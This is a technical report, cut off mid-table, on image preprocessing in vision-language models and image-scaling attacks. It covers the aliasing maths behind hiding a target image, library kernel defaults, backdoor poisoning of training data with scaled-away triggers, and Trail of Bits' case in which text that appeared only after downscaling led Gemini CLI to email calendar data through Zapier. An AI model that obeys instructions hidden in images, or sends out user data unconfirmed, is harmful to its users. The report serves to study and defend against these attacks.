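# Transparency of input preprocessing as a security measure in machine learning

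## What happens to an input before the model sees it, and what making it visible means

A machine learning model that works on images receives an array of numbers, not the file a person uploads. A chain of programs produces that array by decoding the picture, turning it upright, converting its colours, cutting it up, shrinking it and rescaling its values. These ordered steps make up the preprocessing pipeline. They exist for ordinary engineering reasons, and few users know about them. They are also part of the system's attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can influence it. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) observed that researchers had studied the weaknesses of models at length but paid little attention to the preprocessing in front of them. Part of an attack surface is hidden when users or developers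 do not know it exists, and making preprocessing visible is one way to reduce that hidden part.

Most of the systems in this report are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. According to the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a standard model has a vision encoder, which compresses the image into features, and a projector, which converts those features into tokens, the small units a language model reads. The language model takes these tokens together with the user's text and writes the answer.

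Since pictures and text end up in one stream, words inside a picture can work as commands. In prompt injection, a model follows instructions placed in the content it processes, although the user did not give them. *Countermind* (2025), a proposal for a security architecture, highlights the risk that a harmless typed request may come with an image containing malicious text. If the model can also operate other software, a crafted image may trigger actions that the user did not request.

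### One photograph, from file to model

An input might be a 4000 by 3000 pixel phone photograph saved as a JPEG file. The order of the preprocessing steps varies between systems, and some steps happen twice.

**Decoding** comes first. A JPEG file stores the strengths of a set of wave patterns, and a decoder computes the pixels from them. Some libraries approximate the standard calculation to run faster, so OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg turn the same file into slightly different pixels, as the benchmark study *SysNoise* (2023) explains. These differences rarely affect the model's answer. In tests reported in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021), changing the decoder lowered image classifiers' accuracy by less than 0.01 per cent.

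**Rotation** can matter much more. A camera held upright often saves its pixels sideways and adds an orientation tag to the file's metadata. A photo viewer applies the tag, but a program that reads only the stored pixels gets a sideways picture. Of the five 3D vision models examined in *Which Way Is Up?* (2026), four ignore the tag. Such photographs are common. An audit in *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) found that 121 of 726 test images carried a tag that changes how a viewer displays them. The same project had to correct its own image loader after pilot experiments in which 7 to 28 per cent of the images were fed in with the wrong orientation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, corrects orientation on its servers. If a service skips this step, the model cannot use the tag to compensate, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI passes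 a file's metadata to its models.

**Colour conversion** is needed because developers train most models on RGB images, which store red, green and blue values, while video hardware often saves memory by using formats that store brightness separately from colour. Converting an image between these formats and back does not restore exactly the same values. The image-processing library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, converts images to RGB before resizing and cropping them.

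**Cropping** cuts the picture to the shape the model expects, and a centre crop discards anything near the edges. Many newer models instead use **tiling**, in which they divide the picture into squares and process each one, so no part has to be discarded.

**Resizing** usually removes the most. It was originally done because image classifiers such as VGG19 and ResNet accept only 224 × 224 pixels. Large vision-language models accept many sizes, and images are resized for them to reduce cost. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, each block of 28 × 28 pixels counts as one token, and newer Claude models take at most 4,784 tokens per image and 2,576 pixels on the longer side. At full size the phone photograph would need 143 × 108 blocks, or 15,444 tokens. Anthropic's servers therefore reduce it to 2212 × 1659 pixels, which fits in 4,740 tokens and keeps about 31 per cent of the pixels.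 The servers then pad the bottom edge with 21 rows of empty pixels, because Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* requires dimensions that are multiples of 28. More tokens also mean slower answers, and Google's *Media resolution* describes its size setting as a way to balance quality against delay and expense.

Services differ widely in how they resize images. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) calculates how several of them resize a 4000 × 3000 photograph and checks the sizing rules against the token counts the services reported.

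| Service and setting | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Claude, newer models | 2212 × 1659 pixels |
| Claude, older size limit | 1270 × 952 pixels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 1,064 tokens; longer side estimated at 2,300 pixels |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4000 × 3000 pixels |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 1824 × 1368 pixels |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default of its host | 4000 × 3008 pixels |

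In the table, the setting named "high" would mislead a sensible developer, because on the two OpenAI models it delivers an image less than half as wide as the default does. The pixel figure for Gemini is inferred from the smallest text the model could read, since Google states its limits in tokens and does not say how many pixels a token covers.

**Recompression** mostly happens on the sender's side. An app may re-encode a picture as a smaller JPEG to shorten the upload, and the service then decodes it again. Anthropic warns that heavy compression can make text hard to read and that repeated passes make this worse.

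**Normalisation** is the last step. The software rescales the pixel values, subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, so that the values fall in the range used in training. This changes nothing a person would recognise in the picture, but the resulting array does not look like a picture until someone reverses the arithmetic.

Several parties control these steps. The app's developer decides on compression and on any cropping or shrinking before upload, and the API provider (the company that runs the model as an online service) sets the size limits and handles orientation. The choice of library determines the decoder and the scaling method; PyTorch, a widely used framework, relies on Pillow, while TensorFlow has its own code. Open models also have their own processor, whose settings for size, mean and standard deviation are in a small configuration file that anyone can download,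 as Hugging Face's *Image processors* describes. None of these parties needs to know what the others did. A provider can therefore state its resizing rule accurately and still give a wrong idea of what happened to a photograph that the app had already reduced to a quarter of its size.

### Presentation view, model view and view mismatch

The presentation view is the version of an input that a person sees on the screen, and the model view is the version that reaches the model after preprocessing. The two almost never match pixel for pixel, but the difference is usually harmless. For example, a photograph of a beach still shows a beach at half the width. A view mismatch is a difference in meaning between the two views, and whether one exists can depend on the question. If a photograph of a cat reaches the model sideways, it still shows a cat, but the correct answer to "which object is on top?"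 may change.

When there is no attacker, mismatches most often come from loss of detail. Vohra and Xu give the example of a car 20 pixels wide in an 8000 × 6000 drone photograph. A person can zoom in and name the car's colour, but by the time the photograph reaches Claude, the car is about 6 pixels wide. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) constructs pairs of images that have opposite correct answers to the same question but become identical, bit for bit, after resizing. No model that receives the resized images can tell them apart, however long it reasons, but a person looking at the originals can. Resizing can also reveal content that nobody could see at full size.

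One upload may have several model views. According to *VTCBench* (2025), the open model InternVL3.5 splits an 896 × 896 pixel image into four 448 × 448 tiles and adds a 448 × 448 thumbnail of the whole image, so the model receives five pictures. The tiles keep the full resolution, while the thumbnail halves the image's width and height. Small print may therefore be legible in a tile but not in the thumbnail, and an object that crosses a tile boundary appears whole only in the thumbnail. Other systems can use more tiles. Liquid AI's LFM2 models cut large images into between 2 and 10 tiles and can add a thumbnail, with a marker that distinguishes it from the tiles, according to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025). The training set-up in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) allows up to 12 tiles.

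Images that are split into tiles may also be resized first. For its tile-based models, such as GPT-5.1, OpenAI scales an image to fit within a 2048-pixel square and then reduces the shorter side to 768 pixels. The phone photograph shrinks to 1024 × 768 before four tiles cover it. "What the model sees" can therefore refer to more than one picture, and anyone who wants to display it must decide which to show.

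Some failures also begin after the model view is complete. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) distinguish the detail lost in preprocessing from two later problems: the patch grid may cut through an object at an awkward place, and a long token sequence may spread the model's attention too thin. When they added white space to images along one axis only, accuracy fell by 5 to 18 per cent, which they attribute to the unusual shape and its effect on how the models encode position. A person shown such an input would see the right image with a white margin and have little reason to object.

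### Showing the result or describing the procedure

"Visible" can mean that users see a preview or that the pipeline is documented. A preview shows the user the model view before or while the model acts on it. Pipeline documentation states which transformations the system applies and with what parameters, in a written description, a configuration file or reference code. Users need no technical knowledge to understand a preview, but it covers one input at a time and helps only if somebody looks at it. Documentation covers every input in advance, including those nobody will ever look at, but readers have to work out what the rules do to a given picture. Providers already publish resizing rules.

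The line between documenting preprocessing and previewing its result is not always clear. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* takes the width and height of an image and returns the dimensions after resizing. It is interactive and handles a particular case, but it shows no picture, so it counts as documentation. Hugging Face's guide includes a few lines of code that turn the processed values back into a viewable image. That is in substance a preview, though only programmers will run it. Anthropic advises developers to inspect the images they send to its API, which shows what their own app did to an image but not what the server does to it afterward.

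End users, developers and auditors use information about preprocessing differently. End users can look at a preview and decline to continue, but they cannot change the pipeline. Developers can shrink images themselves under settings they know, or choose another scaling method. Auditors, who assess a system from outside for a customer or a regulator, may need only the documentation. Cakiroglu and colleagues examined 20 resize configurations without access to any model and found that their method could produce a pair of indistinguishable images for 17 of them.

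Attackers can read the same documentation as users. Security researchers classify attackers by what they can inspect. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) defines the black-box setting as one in which the attacker can send images and text to a model and read its answers but can't see its internal calculations. White-box access also lets the attacker inspect the internals, including the model's parameters. Preprocessing fits awkwardly into this scheme because an attacker can know the whole pipeline without knowing anything about the model. That is enough to attack the resizing step, which, according to Quiring and colleagues, requires knowing only the scaling algorithm and the target size. Published documentation supplies this kind of knowledge, and a preview lets an attacker with an ordinary account check a manipulated image before using it on someone else.

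### The claim in five links

The case for visibility as a security measure is a chain:

1. The presentation view and the model view can differ in meaning.
2. Attackers can exploit the difference.
3. Visibility lets somebody notice it.
4. Whoever notices can act on it.
5. Disclosure helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

Every link has to hold, and a preview may fail at a different link than documentation does. The lost car and the identical pairs already establish the first link but not the second, because a blurred detail is an accident and an attacker needs control over what the model receives.

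On the third link, there is good reason to think people need help. As Vohra and Xu note, a user who does not know the sizing rules cannot tell whether a wrong answer came from the model or from the shrinking. The model's answer is not a reliable warning either. When preprocessing had removed the relevant detail, Claude and Gemini answered about half the time that they could not tell, but Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43 to 48 per cent of such cases, against 5 to 9 per cent for Claude. Users therefore lack a reliable warning, but a preview might not supply one, because they may not look at it, or may look at a thumbnail and miss what is wrong in a tile.

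The fourth link depends on who notices the problem. A user who spots a strange preview can stop that request if the system waits for an answer, but when software sends the images automatically, no user is there to stop it. A developer who finds a risky step in the documentation can fix it for everyone, but only if the step runs in the developer's own code and not on the provider's servers.

The fifth link is a comparison, and its baseline should be what an attacker could find out anyway. Publishing the scaling method gives away little if an attacker can work it out from a few dozen test images, but otherwise it could save them considerable work.

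## How resizing can change what an image shows

Ordinary resizing loses detail, but in an image-scaling attack, someone alters an image so that it shows one thing at full size and another after downscaling. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described such attacks on deep learning applications, and Xiao, Chen and colleagues automated them in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). In one of their examples, a photograph of sheep becomes a photograph of a wolf when downscaled. The method is fairly easy to reproduce. According to Bentham's Gaze's *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms*, a group of students at University College London rebuilt it for a coursework assignment without using the published code.

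Resizing changes the image before the model runs. If the resized image shows a wolf, a model that outputs "wolf" has classified its input correctly, and a better model would give the same answer. The attack works because of the arithmetic of resizing.

### Downscaling as sampling

When a program shrinks an image, it computes each new pixel from a group of source pixels. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) divides the usual procedure into four phases. The program projects the new pixel onto a position in the source, which may fall between two pixels. It then gathers the source pixels near that position, weights each one by its distance, and adds up the weighted values.

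Engineers call the weighting rule a kernel. Its width, σ, is the number of neighbouring source pixels along one axis that the algorithm combines into one output pixel. The scaling ratio, β, is the source size divided by the target size along one axis, which is also the distance, in source pixels, between adjacent sampling positions.

The common scaling methods differ mainly in their kernels. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies the closest pixel. Bilinear scaling uses weights that fall linearly with distance from the centre, while bicubic and Lanczos scaling use curved kernels that reach further. Area scaling takes the unweighted average of the pixels in the block that the new pixel replaces.

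If the kernel's step β is larger than its width σ, the kernel skips some source pixels. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein et al., 2020) gives the example of a row of nine pixels that a bilinear kernel of width 2 reduces to two. The first output pixel is the mean of the third and fourth source pixels, and the second is a copy of the seventh. The other six source pixels could have any value without affecting the result.

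### Aliasing

A row of pixels is a signal, much like a sound recording. Broad shapes correspond to low frequencies and fine detail to high ones. According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, samples determine a signal only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency, which means at least two samples per repetition of the finest pattern. With fewer, several signals fit the same samples, and a pattern may appear in the output that was not in the original. This effect, called aliasing, is why a finely striped shirt can shimmer with broad false bands on a screen.

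Suppose a program shrinks a picture by copying every fifth pixel. The finest stripes it can reproduce repeat every 10 source pixels. If the stripes repeat every 6 pixels, each sample lands one pixel earlier in the pattern than the last, so the sampled pattern repeats only after six samples, or 30 source pixels. The output therefore shows stripes five times as broad as the real ones. Stripes that repeat every 5 pixels become one flat colour, because every sample lands on the same part of the pattern.

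The standard remedy is antialiasing, which removes detail too fine for the smaller image before sampling. Software usually does this by stretching the kernel in proportion to β, so that each output pixel blends a larger neighbourhood. Most of the differences between libraries result from whether they apply antialiasing.

Quiring and colleagues describe image-scaling attacks as targeted aliasing. The attacker adds a fine pattern whose spacing matches the sampling positions. At full size the pattern looks like faint texture or is invisible, but after sampling it makes up the whole image. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) notes that the altered images, viewed at full scale, contain a repeating pattern whose frequency depends on the input and output sizes.

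### The attacker's two aims

Let S be the innocent source image, T the small target image that the attacker wants the model to receive, and Δ the changes made to S. The attack image is S + Δ. It has to meet two aims at once: its scaled version should match T, and at full size it should look like S. Quiring and colleagues write this as a constrained minimisation:

minimise ‖Δ‖₂²

subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

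The first line minimizes the total change, measured as the sum of squared differences between the altered and original pixels. The second requires every pixel of the scaled result to be within a small tolerance ε of the target. The altered values must also stay in the range an image file can store, normally 0 to 255.

An attacker could easily achieve either aim alone, by sending the wolf image if appearance did not matter or leaving the sheep image unchanged if the output did not matter. Achieving both is harder, and how hard depends on how many pixels have to change.

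The formula depends on the exact target size, so an error in that size weakens the attack. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* describes an experiment that hid 299 × 299 images inside 2000 × 2000 ones, to match the input size of a classifier called Inception. The attack worked almost every time on Inception. Given the same images, VGG, a classifier with a different input size, almost never recognised the hidden image, although it did become worse at recognising the visible one. An attacker who has the size slightly wrong could therefore still do damage, but would lose control over what the model receives.

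### How few pixels decide the result

Quiring and colleagues trace the attack to the unequal influence of source pixels. If only a few of them have much weight, the attacker can change those and leave the rest of the picture alone. They give an upper bound for the share r of source pixels that the scaling considers:

r ≤ (σh × σv) / (βh × βv)

The letters h and v stand for horizontal and vertical. For a square image with the same kernel in both directions, the bound is (σ/β)². It can exceed 1, in which case neighbouring kernel windows overlap and the program uses some pixels more than once.

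If a program shrinks an image from 1,120 × 1,120 pixels to 224 × 224, the ratio β is 5, and 1,254,400 source pixels become 50,176.

- Nearest-neighbour scaling has a width of 1 and reads 1/25 of the source, or 4 per cent.
- A bilinear kernel with a fixed width of 2 reads at most 4/25, or 16 per cent.
- Area averaging has a width of 5, equal to β, and reads all of it.

Bilinear scaling can use fewer pixels than its upper bound suggests. With the centred grid that Shocher describes and β = 5, output pixel number n sits at source position 5n + 2, counting from zero. This is always a whole number, so the kernel gives full weight to one source pixel and none to its neighbours. Fixed-width bilinear scaling therefore uses only 4 per cent of the pixels, the same as nearest-neighbour. The standard bicubic kernel also has zero weight at whole-pixel distances, so its bound of 64 per cent is also too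 high at this ratio. At β = 4 the positions fall halfway between pixels, and the bilinear kernel blends two of them along each axis. The protection a method gives can therefore vary with the size of the upload, which a developer who relied on the method's name would not expect.

A single row shows what the attacker gains. Take light grey pixels with the value 200, on a scale where 0 is black and 255 is white, and shrink the row by a factor of four. In each block of four, the attacker sets to 0 the one pixel that nearest-neighbour scaling will copy:

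200, 200, 0, 200

Nearest-neighbour returns 0 for every block, so the output is black. Averaging returns 600/4 = 150, a somewhat darker grey. A centred bilinear kernel of width 2 averages the middle two pixels and returns 100.

The attack is even harder to see in a two-dimensional image. With 4 × 4 blocks, the attacker has to change only one pixel in sixteen, which lowers the block's average from 200 to 187.5. A viewer who cannot make out single pixels sees something close to that average. To make area scaling return black, the attacker would have to blacken all sixteen pixels, which would make the full-size image black too. Because area scaling averages the pixels, the attacker cannot change the output without changing the visible picture by a similar amount.

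Quiring and colleagues show the same effect in photographs by hiding a cat in another picture at β = 4. With a kernel width of 1, the cat was invisible at full size. With a width of 2, for which the bound is 25 per cent, the cat showed through. With a width of 4, every pixel had to change and the attack failed.

The attacker cannot control the kernel but can usually choose the size of the image. For a fixed kernel, the share of pixels that affect the resized image falls with the square of β, so doubling the source's width and height cuts the share the attacker must alter to a quarter. However, *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* notes that an abnormally large image may itself attract attention.

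The ratios in current services are often smaller than 5. For a newer Claude model, the phone photograph in the previous section shrinks from 4000 to 2212 pixels in width, so β is about 1.8 and even a kernel of width 2 leaves no gaps. For OpenAI's tile-based models, the width falls from 4000 to 1024 pixels, so β is about 3.9. If the server does this in one pass with a fixed bilinear kernel, at most 26 per cent of the pixels affect the output. If it first shrinks the image to 2048 pixels and then halves it, each pass has a ratio of about 2 and every pixel can contribute. Both methods are consistent with the published sizes.

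Shocher's experiments confirm that shrinking an image in steps can give a different result from shrinking it directly. He reduced 50 image crops from 2,047 to 255 pixels, either directly or in up to five steps. With the resizing functions of common libraries, both the resized image and a classifier's top answer changed with the number of steps. The experiments measured stability and did not include attacks, but they suggest that an attack image designed for one direct reduction may not work as planned if an app has already shrunk it on the phone.

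Area scaling uses every pixel, but it can still erase differences between images because it averages the pixels in each block. A block with the values 150, 250, 150, 250 has the same average as a block with the value 200 throughout, although one is striped and the other plain. The indistinguishable image pairs that Cakiroglu and colleagues constructed exploit this kind of cancellation. They report that area scaling, at the whole-number ratios they studied, is equivalent to a filter that lets different images produce exactly the same output. Area scaling therefore makes it hard to put a chosen picture into the model's input without people noticing it, but someone can still make an image in which the decisive fact is visible to people and lost in resizing.

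### What the libraries do

Whether a system is exposed depends on code that its developers probably did not write. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three imaging libraries and recorded the kernel width of each scaling method. This was the state of affairs in 2020:

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
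| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not available | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

If the kernel's width depends on the scaling ratio β, the kernel widens as the image is shrunk further, so it always covers the source. At β = 5, bilinear scaling in Pillow combines 10 pixels along each axis, while OpenCV and TensorFlow combine 2. Neighbouring windows in Pillow also overlap, so a change that helps an attacker control one output pixel disturbs the next, which makes the attack harder. Caffe, PyTorch and TensorFlow all used bilinear scaling by default, but Caffe relied on OpenCV and PyTorch on Pillow, so the default left gaps between windows in Caffe and TensorFlow but not in PyTorch.

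Some of this has since improved, most clearly in PyTorch's image library, torchvision. The documentation for older versions describes a default that depended on how the program stored the picture. Resizing applied antialiasing to a Pillow image but not to a tensor (the array format PyTorch uses for calculations). A developer who converted the image to a tensor before resizing it could thus lose the protection without any warning. According to the current documentation, antialiasing has been on by default for both formats since torchvision 0.17. It applies only to bilinear and bicubic scaling, and developers can still turn it off for tensors.

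OpenCV has kept its old default. OpenCV's *Geometric Transformations of Images* recommends the area method for shrinking, but the resize function on the same page uses bilinear scaling unless the developer chooses otherwise. The documentation for the pre-release of version 5 has the same recommendation and default. OpenCV's *interface.h File Reference* lists no antialiasing switch among the modes, so a developer who wants protection has to pick the area method by name.

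In TensorFlow 2.0, the resize function defaults to bilinear scaling with antialiasing off, according to the TensorFlow reference. Turning antialiasing on makes the kernel widen as the image shrinks. *Resize images to size using the specified interpolation method*, from the documentation for keras3, the R version of Keras, lists the same defaults.

Pillow remains the most protective of these libraries, with two exceptions. The first is the nearest-neighbour filter, which uses only one input pixel for each output pixel, while bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos resizing use all the pixels that may contribute to an output value, as Pillow's *Concepts* explains. The second is shrinking a picture with a geometric transformation other than the resize operation, because Pillow's bilinear filter then uses only a 2 × 2 neighbourhood and its bicubic filter only 4 × 4. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), a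 benchmark of how fast different libraries prepare images, used such a transformation in its Pillow tests and explicitly disabled antialiasing in torchvision and in Nvidia's loading library DALI. The statement "we resize with Pillow" would be true of a program that shrinks images this way, but it would mislead an auditor.

Developers may also use a resizing kernel from a library they didn't choose. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) reports that MXNet's resizing function is a wrapper around OpenCV and that Keras 2.6 shares TensorFlow's implementation. A year earlier, Quiring and colleagues had listed Keras as using Pillow. The two papers may have examined different functions, but a developer who read only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which library a given program uses to resize images.

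Even nearest-neighbour scaling, which involves no blending, varies between libraries because they round positions differently and so copy different pixels. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* shows this with a 6 × 6 test image made to magnify the effect. Pillow's nearest-neighbour method reduced the image to solid black, and OpenCV's to solid white. According to the paper, ordinary photographs may show no obvious difference. But an attacker could design an image so that a preview drawn with one library looks harmless while the server, using another, gives the model something else.

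### Whether people notice

Quiring and colleagues tested the attacker's two aims separately. For the first, they paired each of 600 source images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a target image of a different class. The scaling ratios ranged from 2 to 10, divided into five intervals with 120 images each. They then scaled the attack images and classified them with VGG19. An attack met the first aim if the network's top five predictions for the scaled image and for the target shared a class.

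By this measure the attack succeeded against nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in all three libraries. The lowest success rate was 87 per cent, for Pillow's bilinear method, where some pairs of images had no solution. Antialiasing made the attacks almost entirely ineffective in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, but that paper tested it on images made for a resize without antialiasing. Quiring and colleagues computed new attack images for Pillow's wide kernels. An attacker who does that can still force the desired output, but must change the full-size picture much more.

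To test whether people would see that change, they recruited 36 participants with different professional backgrounds. Each participant received three attack images for each interval of ratios and chose one or more of three classes: the source image's, the hidden target's and an unrelated one. An attack counted as successful if the participant chose only the source class.

With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most attacks once the ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, they noticed the hidden image every time. Pillow's nearest-neighbour method did not offer this protection. The results fit the pixel-share bound well, since attacks became hard to see where few pixels had to change and stayed obvious where the kernel covered the whole source.

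The rates probably overstate how often people would notice a hidden image in practice. The participants knew that a picture might contain more than one subject, and the right answer was among the three options in front of them. Someone who glances at a photograph before uploading it has neither advantage. The hidden images were also complete photographs. In their later work on detection, Quiring and colleagues consider attacks in which source and target differ only in a limited area, which leaves less for a viewer to notice. Hidden text for a vision-language model could be of this kind, and the 2020 study did not measure how often people notice it.

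The participants saw only full-size attack images, so the study measures how well people can detect an attack without a preview of the scaled result. At scaling ratios above 5, they mostly could not detect attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow scaling. A preview would have shown them the hidden picture, because the attack works only if the scaled image matches the target, but the study did not test how they would have responded to one.

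## What resizing attacks have achieved against deployed systems

In the experiments on whether people notice hidden images, the researchers did the scaling themselves, so they knew the algorithm and the target size. An attack on a running service has to work despite whatever the operator's code does to the image. Successful attacks on such services are therefore better evidence that preprocessing is part of the hidden attack surface.

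### Cloud services and training data

Xiao and colleagues attacked the image services of Microsoft Azure, Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud business), Baidu and Tencent in 2019. The services did not reveal their scaling algorithm or target size, but the altered images still caused obvious misclassifications. In an example from *Prompt Injection con Advesarial Preprocesing Attacks en Imágenes usando Anamorpher* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, the image service describes an altered picture of sheep as a white wolf. The 2019 attacks also worked on mainstream web browsers, which shrink pictures without using a model.

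These services only label images. A wrong label does harm when another program relies on it, such as a filter meant to block certain images. Xiao and colleagues also pointed out that altered images could corrupt a model's training data.

Quiring and Rieck tested that second use in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020). In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern to some training images and changes their labels, so that the network learns to give the attacker's chosen label whenever the pattern appears. Anyone who looks through the images can normally see the pattern, so Quiring and Rieck used image scaling to hide it until the images were shrunk.

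The pattern was a black square in the lower-left corner of the image. The images measured 256 × 256 pixels and the network accepted 32 × 32, so the scaling ratio β was 8 and TensorFlow's fixed bilinear kernel used at most one source pixel in sixteen. Altering 5 per cent of the training images was enough for the attack to work almost every time, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Hiding the square did not lower the success rate, either in the training images or in the images shown to the trained network. At full size, the hidden square left some odd noise in the corner, which a quick check would probably miss.

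A second version of the attack left all the labels correct. Quiring and Rieck blended a faint copy of one picture, such as a photo of a dog, into training pictures of cats, and the network learned to classify that dog as a cat. Here the scaling attack spread the change over the whole picture, and even a close look did not reveal it.

Two automatic checks available at the time shrink an image, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. Neither reliably found the black square, because it was too small to affect the comparison. On the blended pictures, the better check, which compared how often each brightness value occurred, caught 94.5 per cent of the manipulated images and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the clean ones. Quiring and Rieck then adjusted their images to keep those counts similar, and the detection rate fell considerably.

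This was a laboratory test with a small network and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny labelled pictures. The attacker also had to know the scaling algorithm and the input size, which an insider would. The experiment is still relevant to deployed systems because the attack deceives the developer. A developer who audits training data by opening the files sees the presentation view, and would have to look at the resized images to find the manipulation. A preview for end users would come too late, since the network has already learned the backdoor.

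### Stolen calendar data

Vision-language models gave attackers more to gain, because a hidden image can now contain instructions for the model. In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits described in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* how its researchers used a hidden image to steal calendar data through the Gemini CLI, a command-line program for using Google's Gemini models.

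The researchers had connected the Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that lets one program operate others, including Google Calendar and email. The user uploaded an image that looked harmless. When the system shrank it, text appeared telling the model to use Zapier, and Zapier sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. The Gemini CLI offered no preview of the shrunken image. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* notes that this makes the attack even less likely to be discovered.

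Besides resizing, the attack required the user to upload the attacker's image, the model to treat text in a picture as an instruction, and Zapier to have access to the calendar. The transfer also needed no approval, because the default configuration for Zapier's server marked the server as trusted in the Gemini CLI's settings, which let every call to its tools go through without confirmation. If the CLI had required confirmation, the user would have seen a request to email calendar data right after uploading an ordinary-looking picture, and could have refused.

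Trail of Bits also reports successful attacks on:

- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's API, reached through a separate command-line tool
- Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers, with a Gemini model behind it
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI product that is not Google's

The post says the problem extends far beyond these products. It shows that the attack can work on each of them, but it gives no success rates and describes the consequences in detail only for the calendar theft. The abstract of a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, claims unauthorised use of tools across Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark. It also names audio conversion and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots, as other preprocessing steps that attackers could use.

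Before each attack, the researchers had to work out how the target system scales images. They released Anamorpher, an open-source program that makes attack images for several common scaling methods, so later attackers have less work.

Vertex AI Studio, the web page where developers try out models on Vertex AI, displayed the uploaded image at full size while the model received the smaller version. Trail of Bits considers the attack particularly effective there. A developer who sees the picture beside the model's answer will naturally assume that the model received the same image. Displaying an image therefore helps only if it is the model view. Showing the full-size image may have been worse than showing none, since a developer with no picture on the screen might have wondered what the model received.

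The post does not report a fix for any of the products. Two Google statements from that summer show how it was approaching related attacks, although neither is a reply to this attack. In June, Google (2025) said that Gemini notifies users when it blocks a prompt injection, for example in a file they want summarised, and links to a help article. These notices can teach users about attacks that Google catches, but users get no warning when an attack succeeds.

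The other statement concerned a flaw that let the Gemini CLI run commands and send out data without showing the user. Google fixed it in July. SC Media quotes Google as saying that its security model for the program centres on sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, and that users without a sandbox see a permanent red warning. Tracebit, which found the flaw, noted that the program ran without a sandbox by default. A sandbox would probably not have prevented the calendar theft, because the data was stored online and left through a service that the program had permission to use.

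### Success rates and the degree of shrinking

Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, tried to measure how often such attacks succeed. Their program makes small changes to a large image, submits it to Gemini 2.5 Flash and scores the response. The score goes up if the attack achieves its goal and down if the image changes too much or the model is unsure. The program then adjusts the image and tries again, for up to 50 rounds. Zeeshan and Satti tested two ways of searching for better changes on 20 images. One succeeded in 87 of 100 trials and the other in 91.

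Inconsistencies in the paper give good reason to doubt these figures. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5 per cent, which matches neither result. It also reports that older attacks without feedback averaged 32.1 per cent and that the new ones reduced decision-making accuracy by over 45 per cent, but neither number appears in the paper's results tables. The timings are inconsistent too. The simpler search needed 23.4 rounds on average and took 127 seconds, but a single call to the model took 26 seconds on average, which leaves time for about five consecutive calls.

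It is also unclear what counted as a success. The paper separately measures how often the model gave an unintended classification or response, and gets the same 87 and 91 per cent. Some trials may therefore have counted because Gemini's answer changed, even if it followed no hidden instruction. The paper calls the changes imperceptible but did not test this with people. By the paper's own measure, the simpler search changed pixel values by an average of about 22 levels out of 255, which many viewers might notice in a smooth area such as a sky.

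In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti report similar success with three scaling methods. Gemini API customers cannot choose which method Google's servers use, so Zeeshan and Satti presumably did at least some of the shrinking themselves. *Chameleon* suggests that a program can automatically improve an attack using a model's answers, but it is weak evidence about Google's own pipeline.

In a later, more careful study, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to work short commands into highly textured scenes, such as a snowy pine forest seen from above or a basket of coffee beans. They used an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, to select training examples. They then made 300 test images from 30 commands and 10 scenes, and fixed the set before testing any of it on four closed models. The attacker in this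 design controls only the image and knows nothing about the target's preprocessing.

Each model received every image at 512 × 512 pixels and again at 64 × 64, with a request to describe it and report any text. Gemini 3 Pro then compared the answers with the hidden command, without access to the image. An attack counted as successful only if the target model missed the command at 512 pixels and read it at 64. The average success rate was 58.75 per cent: 62.67 per cent for Qwen3.5-Plus, 60.33 for GPT-4o, 57.67 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.33 for Gemini-3-Flash.

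These results came after three rounds of training, and a fourth round made the attack less effective on all four models. An existing generator that can embed text-like patterns in pictures averaged 41.08 per cent in the same test, so an attacker could get much of the effect without special training.

Zhao and colleagues then shrank the same 300 images less severely. The scaling ratios in the table follow from the image sizes.

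| Size after shrinking | Scaling ratio β | Average success | Individual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 58.75% | 54.33% to 62.67% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 17.68% | 7.0% to 30.7% |
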